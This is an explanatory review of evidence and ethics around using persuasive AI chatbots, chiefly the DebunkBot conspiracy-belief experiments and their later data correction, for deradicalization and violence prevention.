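# Using persuasive AI for deradicalization and violence prevention: the evidence and the ethics

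## What deradicalization is and what AI persuasion might add

Deradicalization is a change of belief away from an ideology that justifies violence. Governments, prisons and charities in many countries run programmes that try to bring it about, mostly through long personal contact between a client and a mentor, counsellor or social worker. In experiments since 2024, conversations with a large language model (an AI system that writes text in reply to text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) have lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories they believed. Some organisations now hope to use such conversations to draw people away from violent extremism. Whether that can work depends on the AI, on what radicalization consists of, and on whether a person who changes their mind becomes any less likely to hurt someone.

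The basic terms have no settled definitions. Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2025), in *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation*, use the US Department of Homeland Security's definition of radicalization, in which a person moves from a non-violent belief system to one that includes a willingness to advocate, facilitate or use unlawful violence for social or political change. They call the process cognitive when it ends in support for violent acts or groups, and behavioural when it ends in committing such an act or joining such a group. Extremism is a wider term, which Jugl, Lösel and colleagues (2021), in *Psychosocial Prevention Programs against Radicalization and Extremism*, use for verbal or active opposition to a society's basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law. A person can therefore be an extremist without approving of violence.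 Violent extremism means supporting or committing violence in the service of an ideology.

Disengagement means stopping violent or group activity, whether or not beliefs change. A man can leave a neo-Nazi group because he is tired of it, or has become a father, and still hold every opinion he held as a member. Practitioners distinguish disengagement from deradicalization partly because they can observe it. They can find out whether a client still attends meetings or whether the police have arrested him again. They cannot observe his beliefs, and a prisoner who hopes for early release has a motive to say his views have changed. States first pursued disengagement through arrest and incentives and only later turned to ideology, according to *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024). Some people still need help after giving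 up the ideology. The former extremists in *Disengagement and reintegration as psychosocial capacity-building after violent extremism* had done so before they entered therapy, but they still struggled to regulate their emotions and to trust what others told them.

### Opinion and action

The psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) make a more far-reaching argument for the separation in *Understanding Political Radicalization*. They describe two pyramids, one for what people think about a political cause and one for what they do for it.

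| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal moral duty to take up violence | Terrorist: takes illegal action that targets civilians |
| Third | Justifier: defends violence for the cause | Radical: takes illegal action for the cause |
| Second | Sympathizer: believes in the cause, does not justify violence | Activist: takes legal political action |
| Base | Neutral: does not care about the cause | Inert: does nothing for it |

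People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a person's place in one does not determine their place in the other. Polls of Muslims in the United States and Britain found that at least five per cent thought suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that this amounts to about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps a few hundred who act. That is around one per cent, which fits their statement that ninety-nine per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them. The figure is only a rough order of magnitude because it rests on survey answers and a loose count of offenders. It also concerns one ideology and is about a decade old. Even if it is off by a factor of several, most of the people whose opinions a programme might change were never going to attack anyone.

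People also turn to violence without holding extremist ideas. McCauley and Moskalenko list revenge, the search for status, escape from personal trouble and love for a friend already in the group as other motives. Opportunity also matters. Humam al-Balawi, who bombed a CIA base in Afghanistan, spent months writing fiery jihadist material online but did not act until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. Drawing on cases and figures like these, McCauley (2020) suggests in *The ABC Model* that efforts to change action might work better if they stopped trying to change opinion.

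If that is right, methods that work by changing beliefs look less promising, but there are two reasons to hesitate. First, McCauley and Moskalenko themselves treat one type of lone attacker as a challenge to their model. These are socially connected people whose sympathy for victims turns into a felt duty to act, such as Clayton Waagner, who shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats. Their opinions and actions seem closely linked. Second, the opinions of bystanders may matter. In a restatement of the model, *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) call for more attention to perceived mass opinion as a force that can encourage or discourage political violence. Changing the opinions of many moderate sympathizers could then reduce violence by others, though that is much harder to demonstrate than a change in one person.

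### What human programmes do, and how well they work

Specialists sort prevention by the people it reaches. Primary prevention addresses a whole population, for instance through school lessons. Secondary prevention addresses people at risk. The British Channel programme does this with the police as a partner, though the vast majority of the people it handles have committed no relevant offence. Tertiary prevention addresses people already involved, and includes the European "exit" programmes that help members leave extremist groups. Many services fit more than one category, and people in the field often call all tertiary work "deradicalization", including work that aims only at disengagement.

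Deradicalization work looks much like social work. A mentor meets the client regularly and does things with them, an exit counsellor helps them break from the group, and others help with mental health, family conflict, housing or a job. Some programmes add discussion of ideology or religion. *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?* (Maiberg, 2026) summarises current advice, which is to build a plan around the individual and to cover social ties, identity, personal needs and wellbeing as well as ideology.

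Evidence that any of this works is thin. Jugl and colleagues screened about 14,000 records and found only nine evaluations that met even their lenient criteria. On average, the programs improved outcomes related to extremism by half a standard deviation, conventionally a medium-sized effect. But the studies are weak evidence, because only one assigned participants at random and some involved people who were far from violence. One evaluated a 100-minute lecture and discussion for 92 Muslim students in Pakistan, and another evaluated a three-month course for 46 young people in the Netherlands.

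*Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) found 17 usable studies among 11,836. It concluded that deradicalization was harder to carry out, and on average less effective, than helping people disengage and return to society, a finding directly relevant to AI persuasion. Evaluators more often reported success for education, job training and social contact than for religious instruction or online attempts to challenge violent ideologies. The underlying studies have serious weaknesses, so this evidence is only suggestive, although a check of work published from 2020 to 2024 largely agreed with it.

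Reviewers with stricter standards found very little usable evidence. In their 2024 review, Lewis and colleagues found 47 studies of how individually managed programmes operate but no adequate test of whether they work. Their 2025 review, on people aged 19 or under outside the criminal justice system, found one test, from a city in East Africa. At-risk young people who received individual support at home as well as group sessions were less likely to join a violent extremist group than those who had only the group sessions. The odds ratio was 0.18 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.90), so the true effect could be very large or slight, and Lewis and colleagues judged the study at serious risk of bias. They add that missing evidence does not show that programmes fail. Some programmes can do harm, however. Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of primary and secondary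 programmes in *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Primary and Secondary Prevention Programs* (2022), and traced most of the negative effects to programmes that singled out particular ethnic or religious groups or concentrated on surveillance.

Some of the weakness comes from habit. Maiberg cites earlier research in which only about half of practitioners measured clients' progress with standardized tools or set criteria. But much of the weakness is hard to avoid, because control groups raise ethical and security objections, data are hard to obtain, and violence is rare. Suppose one client in a hundred would otherwise commit violence and a programme halves the risk. A trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. No exit programme has anything like that number, so evaluators measure attitudes instead,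 and experimenters with AI have done the same.

### How a persuasive dialogue works

A language model might mainly help programmes reach more people and talk with them for longer. Blasiak (2026), in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (preventing and countering violent extremism), argues that existing online measures tend to make a single contact, such as an advertisement that steers someone towards a support service, and then lose the person. A chatbot could keep the exchange going and adapt to what the person writes. Blasiak calls such possibilities largely untested in this field, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, an intergovernmental security body, takes much the same view of generative AI in prevention generally in its *Ethical Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Human programmes seem to do best when they provide jobs,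 training and company, but a language model mainly supplies argument. It may argue far better than the online efforts that evaluators found disappointing, but that remains to be tested on people at risk.

The experiments so far follow a common pattern. A participant writes down a theory they believe and the evidence that convinces them. A language model condenses this into one sentence, the focal belief, which the participant rates from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Each step on the scale is one belief point. Software then inserts the sentence and the participant's reasons into the system prompt, instructions that the operator (the organisation deploying the model) writes and the participant normally does not see. The prompt instructs the model to argue against the focal belief in a debunking dialogue and for it in a promoting dialogue. Because the two prompts differ by only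 a few words, the technique is dual use, meaning that it serves harmful ends as readily as protective ones. Some operators add a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade with accurate claims only, and developers can also train a model to favour accurate claims.

The participant and the model then exchange several messages. The model generates each reply from everything written so far, so it can address the evidence the person gave. If someone thinks NASA staged the moon landings because the flag appears to wave, the model might explain that a horizontal rod held the flag out and that cloth swings for longer with no air to slow it. If the person then brings up the missing stars, the next reply can discuss camera exposure. Someone writing a leaflet has to guess which of these points matters to the reader.

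After the conversation the participant rates the same sentence again. A fall in the rating proves little by itself, because people whom researchers select for extreme answers tend to answer less extremely the second time. Researchers therefore assign participants at random either to the debunking dialogue or to a control conversation, in which the same model chats about an unrelated subject, and compare the changes:

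effect = (change in the debunking group) − (change in the control group)

In a made-up example, if average belief falls from 80 to 65 after debunking and from 80 to 78 after the control conversation, the effect is −15 − (−2) = −13 belief points. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. The standardized effect here would be 0.65 in size if the standard deviation were 20, but 0.43 if it were 30. The same 13 points can therefore look larger in a study that admits only convinced believers, because their ratings vary less.

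Even with random assignment, participants who have just read several paragraphs against a belief can guess which answer the researchers hope for. And if the most committed believers quit the debunking dialogue more often than the control conversation, the remaining participants will seem more persuadable than the original group. Asking participants to rate their belief again weeks later shows whether the change lasts, provided enough of them return.

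Rational persuasion gives a person reasons they can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses or exploits their reasoning, though philosophers dispute exactly where it begins. Requiring every statement to be true does not rule out manipulation, because a persuader can still mislead someone by selecting and arranging true statements, which is called paltering. Coercion uses force or threats to narrow a person's choices, as when a court requires someone to attend a programme to stay out of prison.

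### Why conspiracy belief stands in for extremism

A conspiracy theory is a claim that powerful actors secretly coordinated to bring about an event. The definition covers true claims as well as false ones, though most of those used in the experiments are false. Conspiracy theories became the main research material largely because they are convenient to study. Believers are plentiful, and researchers can recruit them through ordinary survey panels, whereas committed extremists are few and have good reasons to avoid researchers. *Physically aggressive conspiracy believers often faced various psycho-social problems* (van der Velden, van Dam and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the share of residents who accept such theories to some degree ranges from 10 per cent in Iceland to 55 per cent in Bulgaria. The theories also make factual claims that a model can dispute. Belief in them was thought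 to resist evidence, so a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand attracted wide notice when it found that belief fell after a short conversation with an AI.

Security officials also became interested in the subject after events such as the storming of the US Capitol, by a crowd that included QAnon followers, and arson attacks on 5G masts, according to *Understanding Unrest*, a study of young people in the Netherlands. CREST's *Risk factors for violent extremist beliefs and parallel problem areas* records that the attackers in Christchurch, El Paso, Halle and elsewhere cited "white genocide" or the "great replacement" in their manifestos. These cases show that some violent people believe conspiracy theories, but not how many believers are violent or whether the theories moved the attackers to act.

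*Linking conspiracy beliefs with violence* (Belton, Mulholland and Murphy, 2025) found 25 relevant publications. Most used one-off surveys of attitudes, and these showed only a weak association between conspiracy belief and violent attitudes. Research on actual violence was scarce and limited to data on extremist offenders. *Understanding Violent Radicalization and Conspiracy Belief in Dutch Youth Aged 16–25* describes an experiment in which people who imagined living in a society full of conspiracies reported stronger violent intentions than people who imagined one with few. However, intentions reported in an imagined scenario may not predict how people actually behave.

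Van der Velden and colleagues surveyed Dutch adults about anxiety, depression, money trouble, lack of support and other problems, then measured the same people's conspiracy beliefs and physical aggression five to seven months later. In an analysis limited to aggressive believers and people who were neither aggressive nor believers, 64 per cent of those with four or more problems were aggressive believers, compared with 4 per cent of those with none. The problems did not distinguish peaceful believers from peaceful non-believers. Hardship was therefore linked much more closely to aggression than to conspiracy belief, and a dialogue that changed the belief would not remove the debts or the depression. The study measured ordinary aggression, including hitting back when hit, so its bearing on extremism is indirect.

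The choice of theories weakens the proxy further. A 2024 study by Enders, Klofstad and Uscinski, discussed by van der Velden and colleagues, found that belief in a conspiracy theory is less strongly connected to support for political violence when the theory is more popular. Experimenters who recruit from the general public and let participants name their own theory will mostly get popular ones, whose believers are of least concern to a violence-prevention service.

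## The DebunkBot experiments and their correction

The evidence that an AI can talk people out of a conspiracy theory starts with Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in September 2024. The chatbot became known as DebunkBot, after the website where the researchers later let the public try it. The participants were American adults who answered online surveys for money. The researchers did not look for extremists or measure violence, so the results concern only conspiracy belief.

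### Recruitment and conversation

Study 1 ran from 19 to 22 January 2024. Participants came from Connect, CloudResearch's pool of paid survey-takers, and quotas kept the sample close to the US census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Of the 1,190 people who started, 70 failed a short writing test that screened out automated or incoherent answers, 13 failed attention checks and 86 quit before the conversation.

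The other participants rated 15 popular conspiracy theories from a standard questionnaire before describing a theory of their own. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest GPT-4 model, summarised each description, and the summary became the focal belief. Costello and colleagues excluded 157 people who had not described a genuine conspiracy theory, 56 who rated their own theory below 50 and 55 whose views the AI had summarised wrongly. By their count, this left 774 believers. All three criteria depend on answers given before the conversation, so the exclusions affect whom the result describes but do not favour either group.

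Software then assigned 60 per cent of the believers to the debunking dialogue and 40 per cent to a control conversation. The system prompt for the debunking dialogue included the participant's starting rating and instructed the model to use simple language and "very effectively persuade" the person to give up the belief. The dialogue opened with what the participant had already written, and the three rounds that followed lasted 8.4 minutes on average. The model's replies often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists, and appeared all at once after a wait.

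Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but they did not know beforehand that it would try to change their minds. The researchers had introduced it as neutral, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) explain in *Just the Facts*, a later set of experiments. People in the control group had a conversation in the same format about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The results did not differ between these topics, and the researchers pooled them.

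### How far belief fell

In Study 1, belief in the focal theory fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). Belief fell by 21.4 per cent from its starting level in the debunking group and by 1.0 per cent in the control group.

Suppose that Maria, an invented participant who behaves exactly like the average, believes that the US government let the attacks of 11 September 2001 happen. She rates the statement at 84 before three rounds with the AI and at 66 afterwards, a drop of 18 points, or 21.4 per cent. Another believer who also starts at 84 but discusses cats and dogs ends at 83. The 17-point difference between their final ratings is roughly the estimated effect of the debunking. The experiment can estimate this effect only for averages, because nobody knows how Maria would have rated the statement if she had discussed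 cats and dogs instead.

At 66, Maria still thinks the theory is more likely true than false, so the "20 per cent" that newspapers repeated does not mean that a fifth of believers gave up their theory. A better measure of that is the share who ended below the midpoint of the scale, which was 27.4 per cent in the debunking group and 2.4 per cent in the control group. The conversation therefore led roughly one believer in four to think their theory more likely false than true. Most of the rest became less sure or did not change their minds.

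The standardized effect in Study 1 was 1.15. A meta-analysis that Costello and colleagues cite found an average of 0.16 across 273 estimates from earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because much of the earlier work tested arguments on randomly chosen people, while the DebunkBot sample contained only believers, which enlarges a standardized effect. But the AI's advantage in points is also considerable.

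More participants in Study 1 named a conspiracy theory than earlier surveys of Americans would suggest, possibly because the list of 15 theories had prompted them. The researchers therefore left the list out of Study 2, which they ran in two waves in February and March 2024. They also asked about theories in more neutral terms and stopped participants from pasting in text. The effect was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7), and 11.0 (5.9 to 16.1) in a supplementary sample from Lucid, a supplier whose respondents tend to pay less attention. Belief also fell for almost every kind of theory that was reasonably common in the sample, including claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election (10.6 points) and theories about COVID-19 (11.8).

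### What "durable" means

The researchers followed up only with participants in Study 1. Of the original 774, 631 answered the same questions again after 10 days and 529, about two thirds, did so after two months. Dropout rates at two months were similar in the debunking and control groups (32.1 and 31.1 per cent), and those who stayed had initially believed about as strongly as those who left. Among people who returned, belief had hardly changed since the end of the conversation. The estimated change over two months was 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.24 to 2.31, so an average rebound of more than two or three points is unlikely in this group.

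The third of participants missing at two months could have gone back to their old beliefs without anyone noticing. Costello and colleagues checked this by assuming that everyone who failed to return had gone back to their starting belief, and still found an effect of 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9). However, they put the missing share at 14 per cent, which is close to the loss at 10 days but less than half the loss at two months. As a rough calculation, if the 32 per cent missing at two months had returned to their starting point and the others had kept the full 16.8-point change, the average effect would be about 11.4 points, which is smaller but still supports the conclusion.

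The effect lasted two months, which shows that participants did more than agree while the argument was on the screen. The study does not show whether it would last a year, or persist after a new event that seems to confirm the theory or after a friend brings the theory up again. The follow-ups recorded beliefs but not what people had read or whom they had talked to in the meantime. Some participants may also have remembered their last answer and repeated it. This seems unlikely to explain two months of stability on a 101-point scale, but it cannot be ruled out with this design. The article's title describes the effect as durable, but the study did not measure whether it lasts for several years, which is what someone running a prevention programme needs to know.

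### Other beliefs and intentions

The conversations also affected beliefs that nobody had discussed. In Study 1, average belief in the theories on the 15-item list, excluding any that matched a participant's focal belief, fell by 3.05 points after debunking and rose by 1.64 points in the control group. The average change is small partly because most people already disbelieved most of the list. For theories that a participant had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points after debunking and 3.3 points in the control group, and the groups still differed by 5.3 points two months later. Learning that one theory rests on poor evidence may have made participants more careful about others, or just more sceptical of everything. The questionnaire included three true conspiracies, such as the tobacco industry's, and debunking did not clearly improve people's ability to tell true conspiracies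 from false ones (p = 0.056).

After debunking, participants in Study 2 said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. These effects were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Whether they are welcome depends on the purpose, because someone who stops speaking to fellow believers escapes a bad influence but also loses the chance to change their minds. Intentions to join a protest in support of the theory fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Few participants had wanted to protest beforehand, so there was little room for a fall.

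The researchers also tried to measure behaviour by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asking the participant to sign it. Many of the petitions turned out to support the theory. Someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, for example, was offered a petition for greater transparency about aliens. When 670 other survey-takers rated the petitions, a majority of raters judged only 199 of 404 to be clearly against the theory, and Costello and colleagues discarded the measure. The article therefore has no usable evidence about behaviour.

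### How accurate the AI was

A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from sample conversations about 11 kinds of theory and rated 127 as true, one as misleading and none as false. This is a good result, but the sample is small enough that the actual rate of false claims could be as high as about 2.3 per cent, if the claims are treated as independent. A typical debunking conversation in the 2026 experiments had 26 claims, so at that rate nearly half of such conversations would contain a false claim. Checking claims one at a time is also a poor way to detect paltering, which is misleading people with true statements.

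About 1.2 per cent of participants in Study 2 named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The prompt still told the model to argue against them. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the interval, from −39 to +52, is too wide to show whether the model raised or lowered belief. Costello and colleagues also report a statistically significant difference between true theories and the others, which is encouraging but depends on about 20 people. An operator who wanted to rely on the model to leave true beliefs alone would need a much larger test.

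### The data problems

In February 2026 the article won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. By June the journal had attached an expression of concern, a notice that it is examining a possible problem with an article. This is not a retraction and does not imply misconduct. The researchers had told the journal about the problem in May, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

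The researchers had learned that other people could not reproduce some of the published numbers from the public dataset. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, describes two faults that they then found. First, the manuscript and the published analysis code applied the screening criteria differently, so the participants analyzed did not exactly match those the article described. Second, an error in merging code had added extra rows to the published dataset. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis that started from the raw data, and reported that its results matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal had not finished checking at that point. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings would change.

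A careful reader of the accepted manuscript could have noticed that its participant counts were inconsistent. The methods section lists 774 believers in Study 1 and 1,553 in Study 2, a total of 2,327, but the abstract gives 2,190. The most likely explanation is that the 1,553 still include the roughly 9 per cent who said the AI had summarised their view inaccurately, although the manuscript says elsewhere that they were excluded. Without them the total would be close to 2,180. For Study 1, the methods section lists 55 people with inaccurate summaries, while the main text gives 3.6 per cent of 1,055, which is 38.

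Looser or stricter screening before the conversation slightly changes the study population and would seldom create an effect where none exists. Extra rows are potentially worse because they can distort the estimate or make it look more precise than it is. How much they did so here depends on whether they were in the published analysis or only in the public file, which is unclear from the notice.

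On 29 September 2026 the researchers replaced the public files with a corrected version, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It contains 748 screened participants from Study 1 and 1,346 from Study 2. The primary analyses include the 2,044 of these 2,094 people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation, 146 fewer than the original abstract gave. The new abstract still gives the fall in belief as about 20 per cent. The researchers now analyse protest intentions only in the second wave of Study 2, because the first wave did not specify which side the protest was on. They also keep the simpler standard errors from the original code, although the article had described robust ones.

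The only corrected effect size in the archive's public description is the rounded 20 per cent. The researchers put the detailed corrected effect sizes in a fuller package on another repository, along with corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials, which suggests that they expect a formal correction. *Science* does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026. The detailed estimates above, including the 16.8 and 12.3 points and the follow-up results, come from the original analysis and will probably change a little.

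### Repetitions

The second experiment in *Just the Facts* is more reassuring than the repaired data file because its data are new. It repeated the debunking dialogue and the control conversation with new participants and a newer model, GPT-5.2. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 in the debunking group and by 1.4 points in the control group. After adjustment for starting belief, the difference was 13.1 points (9.7 to 16.5), close to the result of the original Study 2. Slightly more people quit the debunking dialogue than the control conversation (5.1 against 2.4 per cent), but the difference was still 12.5 points when everyone who quit was counted as unchanged. An earlier experiment in the same article, with a GPT-4 model, found a smaller fall of 10.9 points but had no control conversation.

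Overlapping teams have extended the result. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found in 955 people that the dialogue worked about equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Other experiments have tested the dialogue on antisemitic theories and, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), on theories about events only days old. These studies make it very unlikely that the 2024 result was due to chance, but they do less to rule out a weakness in the shared procedure, since many of the same people designed them.

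Independent confirmation is harder to find. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Because Nyhan had no part in the original work, this is the most valuable check so far, but he and his students do not seem to have published an account of it. Without one, outsiders cannot know how many people took part, how closely the procedure followed the original or how large the effects were.

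Dollman (2025) called *Debunkbot Analysis* a replication, but he studied a different group, visitors to the public DebunkBot website, using data from Costello. More than 30,000 people had visited the site since September 2024, but most did not finish a conversation, and about a third of respondents asked the researchers not to use their data. Among the conversations Dollman could analyse, 61 per cent ended with the visitor less certain of the theory, 23 per cent with no change and 17 per cent with more certainty. The most common single pattern, at 9 per cent, was complete certainty both before and after.

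The website had no control group, so some of the change would probably have happened anyway. Dollman also suspected that some visitors were trolling, which the site may have encouraged by inviting people to test their beliefs against an AI. These numbers cannot confirm the size of the effect, but they show that many unpaid visitors also lowered their ratings and that a sizeable minority raised theirs.

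Some of the difference between DebunkBot's debunking and control groups might come from reflection that almost any prompt could have produced. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024), the AI asked believers to reflect on how certain they were of their theory and why, without arguing against it. Their conviction weakened, but so did the conviction of people who reflected without a chatbot. DebunkBot's control group had also written down their theory and evidence, but then spent eight minutes on cats, firefighters or doctors while the debunking group kept thinking about the theory.

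### Do participants only want to please?

Participants who guess the result the researchers want might lower their ratings to please them. The 2026 experiments allow two tests of this.

In one condition, the researchers told 132 participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. If people were adjusting their answers to please the researchers, this warning should have produced a larger fall in belief. Belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. This is evidence against that explanation, but it is limited because the warning could also have put people on their guard, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points.

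The other test, which is more convincing, added a condition in which the AI declared the theory false and tried to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Participants could tell just as easily what the researchers wanted, but their belief fell by only 3.8 points. Even if that whole drop was politeness, about 7 of the 10.9 points in the standard dialogue would remain. Reflecting on the theory could also explain at most about 3.8 points, since these participants spent the conversation on their theory too.

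The original data also help address a related worry, that participants might have been rating the AI's sentence rather than their own belief. The focal belief often included the evidence a person had cited, so someone who conceded a detail might lower the rating while still believing the theory. For 303 people in Study 1, the theory closely matched an item on the 15-item list, which they had rated before describing anything. The effect on that fixed item was 12.0 points (7.5 to 16.6), lower than the headline figure, although the intervals overlap.

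Politeness probably explains a small part of the effect, and most of it looks like a real change in the answers people would give on a survey. An action that requires some sacrifice from the participant would be better evidence than any rating, but the failed petitions were the original studies' only attempt to measure one.

### Are they committed believers?

Critics can reasonably object that the participants, who fill in surveys for a few dollars, are not the people who lose their families over a conspiracy theory. The researchers have a partial answer, which is that participants signed up without knowing the subject was conspiracy theories and few left when they found out, so they had not come looking for someone to change their minds. The average starting rating in the 2026 experiments was above 80.

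But someone can be 95 per cent sure that Lee Harvey Oswald did not act alone and rarely think about it. A better indicator of commitment is how important a person considers the theory to their view of the world, and the effect was smaller among people who rated their theory as highly important. Among those in the 2024 studies who chose the highest level of importance, it was 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. A second method of analysis gave a typical effect of 9.7 points for this group. In the 2026 experiment with a control group, people who called their theory very or extremely important moved by 9.8 points and the others by 14.7, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants who believed nearly everything on the 15-item list moved by 9.1 points. The most committed believers in these samples seem to change their minds perhaps half to two thirds as much as the rest.

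The effect was smaller in people with little trust in AI or in institutions, and deep distrust of institutions is common among the people prevention services most want to reach. But participants with minimal trust in AI still moved by roughly 10 points.

Some evidence points the other way. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and belief fell most among those who had denied the result most strongly. The theory was politically charged, and the participants' party leader promoted it. But people who start at the top of a scale have the most room to fall, and strongly denying the result in a survey is much less extreme than storming a building.

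People would also have to choose to use a service that offered such conversations. Of those who came to the DebunkBot website of their own accord, 68 per cent leaned towards or identified with the Democrats, and more held a doctorate than had stopped at high school, according to Dollman's figures. Many had come because of news coverage of the *Science* article, so another invitation might attract different people. Costello and colleagues thought it quite unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot at all, and they had not tested the chatbot on people who take part in conspiracy groups or events.

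## Which part of the conversation changes minds

DebunkBot might persuade people by supplying facts, writing fluently and at length, staying polite, answering each person's own reasons or appearing to have no political side. A prevention service needs to know which of these changes minds, because a method that depends on evidence will suit a client who is mistaken about the facts better than one who joined a group for company. Costello and colleagues designed the experiments in *Just the Facts* to separate the effects of these features.

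### Removing one ingredient at a time

The first experiment compared the standard debunking dialogue with seven altered versions, each of which changed one feature. If belief falls much less in an altered version, the missing feature was important, and if it falls as far as before, the dialogue can work without that feature, although the feature may still help a little. The 1,290 participants all talked with GPT-4 and had an average starting belief rating of 81.8. The standard version had 333 participants, and the others had between 127 and 164 each.

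| Version | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |
| Inform only | The AI had to describe the evidence, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Short replies | The AI had to be as brief as it could | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
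| Aim disclosed | Participants heard beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
| Debate | Participants heard that they would be debating the AI | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| General summary | The rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| Early rating | Participants rated the belief before describing their evidence | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |

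Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard one. The other versions may still differ moderately from the standard one, because with groups of this size the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard version's effect.

In the version without facts, the prompt told GPT-4 not to use counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason. GPT-4 used stories and analogies instead, and in 91 per cent of its opening messages it acknowledged the participant's feelings and asked them to think of the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 11 September. Its conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Among participants who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7 per cent ended below it, compared with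 16.5 per cent in the standard version.

Part of the 3.8-point fall would have happened without any argument, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group. Subtracting 1.4 from both figures leaves about 2.4 points without facts and 9.5 with them, so the version without facts had roughly a quarter of the effect. This estimate is rough because the control group came from a later experiment with a newer model.

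Another limitation is that the "no facts" instruction removed citations and logical argument as well as specific facts, and the model replaced them with emotional material that the standard version hardly used. An AI that contradicts someone and refuses to give a reason may also simply be annoying. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the combination of reasons and evidence matters, but it cannot show which part matters most.

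The inform-only version is probably the most useful for anyone building a service. Its prompt asked the model for accurate information about the state of the evidence, including why particular claims were true or false, but did not ask it to change anyone's mind. Belief fell about as far as with the standard version. After adjustment for starting belief, the estimated difference ranges from 3.7 points worse to 4.9 points better. The model's replies still went mostly against the theories, as expected when most of the theories are false, so a participant might not have noticed much difference between the two versions. But an operator who is uneasy about instructing an AI to persuade people can apparently leave out that instruction with little loss of effect.

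Long replies were not necessary either. Instructing the AI to be brief cut its average output per conversation from 1,226 words to 588, and the number of factual claims from 26 to 18. This counts against the idea that the AI persuades people by giving them more material than they can answer.

The second experiment, with 903 participants, also tested whether a conversation is necessary. One group read a single message that the AI had written in answer to their stated reasons. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after the usual three rounds of dialogue. Measured against the control group, the message had an estimated 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect (interval 58 to 101 per cent). In the message group, 0.8 per cent of people dropped out, compared with 5.1 per cent in the dialogue group.

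Most of the effect thus seems to come from one well-targeted answer. That weakens the argument that chatbots are useful in violence prevention because they can hold a person's attention for longer than an advertisement can. A longer exchange may still help a service win trust or refer someone to a counsellor, but these experiments did not measure either.

### Facts, questions and listening

Human programmes rely heavily on the relationship between client and mentor. To find out how much a friendly manner contributed to the AI's effect, Costello and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rate the AI's opening messages for 16 persuasive strategies. In the inform-only and short-reply versions, the AI kept nearly all of its factual rebuttal but did much less to validate the participant or look for common ground, by more than one standard deviation in each case. Belief still fell as far as in the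 standard version. Because participants were randomly assigned to the versions, this is fairly strong evidence that rapport is not necessary for changing a conspiracy belief.

Comparisons across conversations support the same conclusion. Each additional standard deviation of factual rebuttal was associated with a further fall of 4.9 points in participants' ratings, and each additional standard deviation of citing sources and experts with a further fall of 3.2 points. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made almost no difference. These correlations, which the researchers looked for after the experiment, could be misleading. For example, someone who lists several precise claims gives the AI more to rebut, and may also care more about evidence. Participants who had lowered their ratings mostly credited facts and logic when the researchers asked them why. Participants who hadn't lowered their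 ratings often complained of thin evidence or a biased AI.

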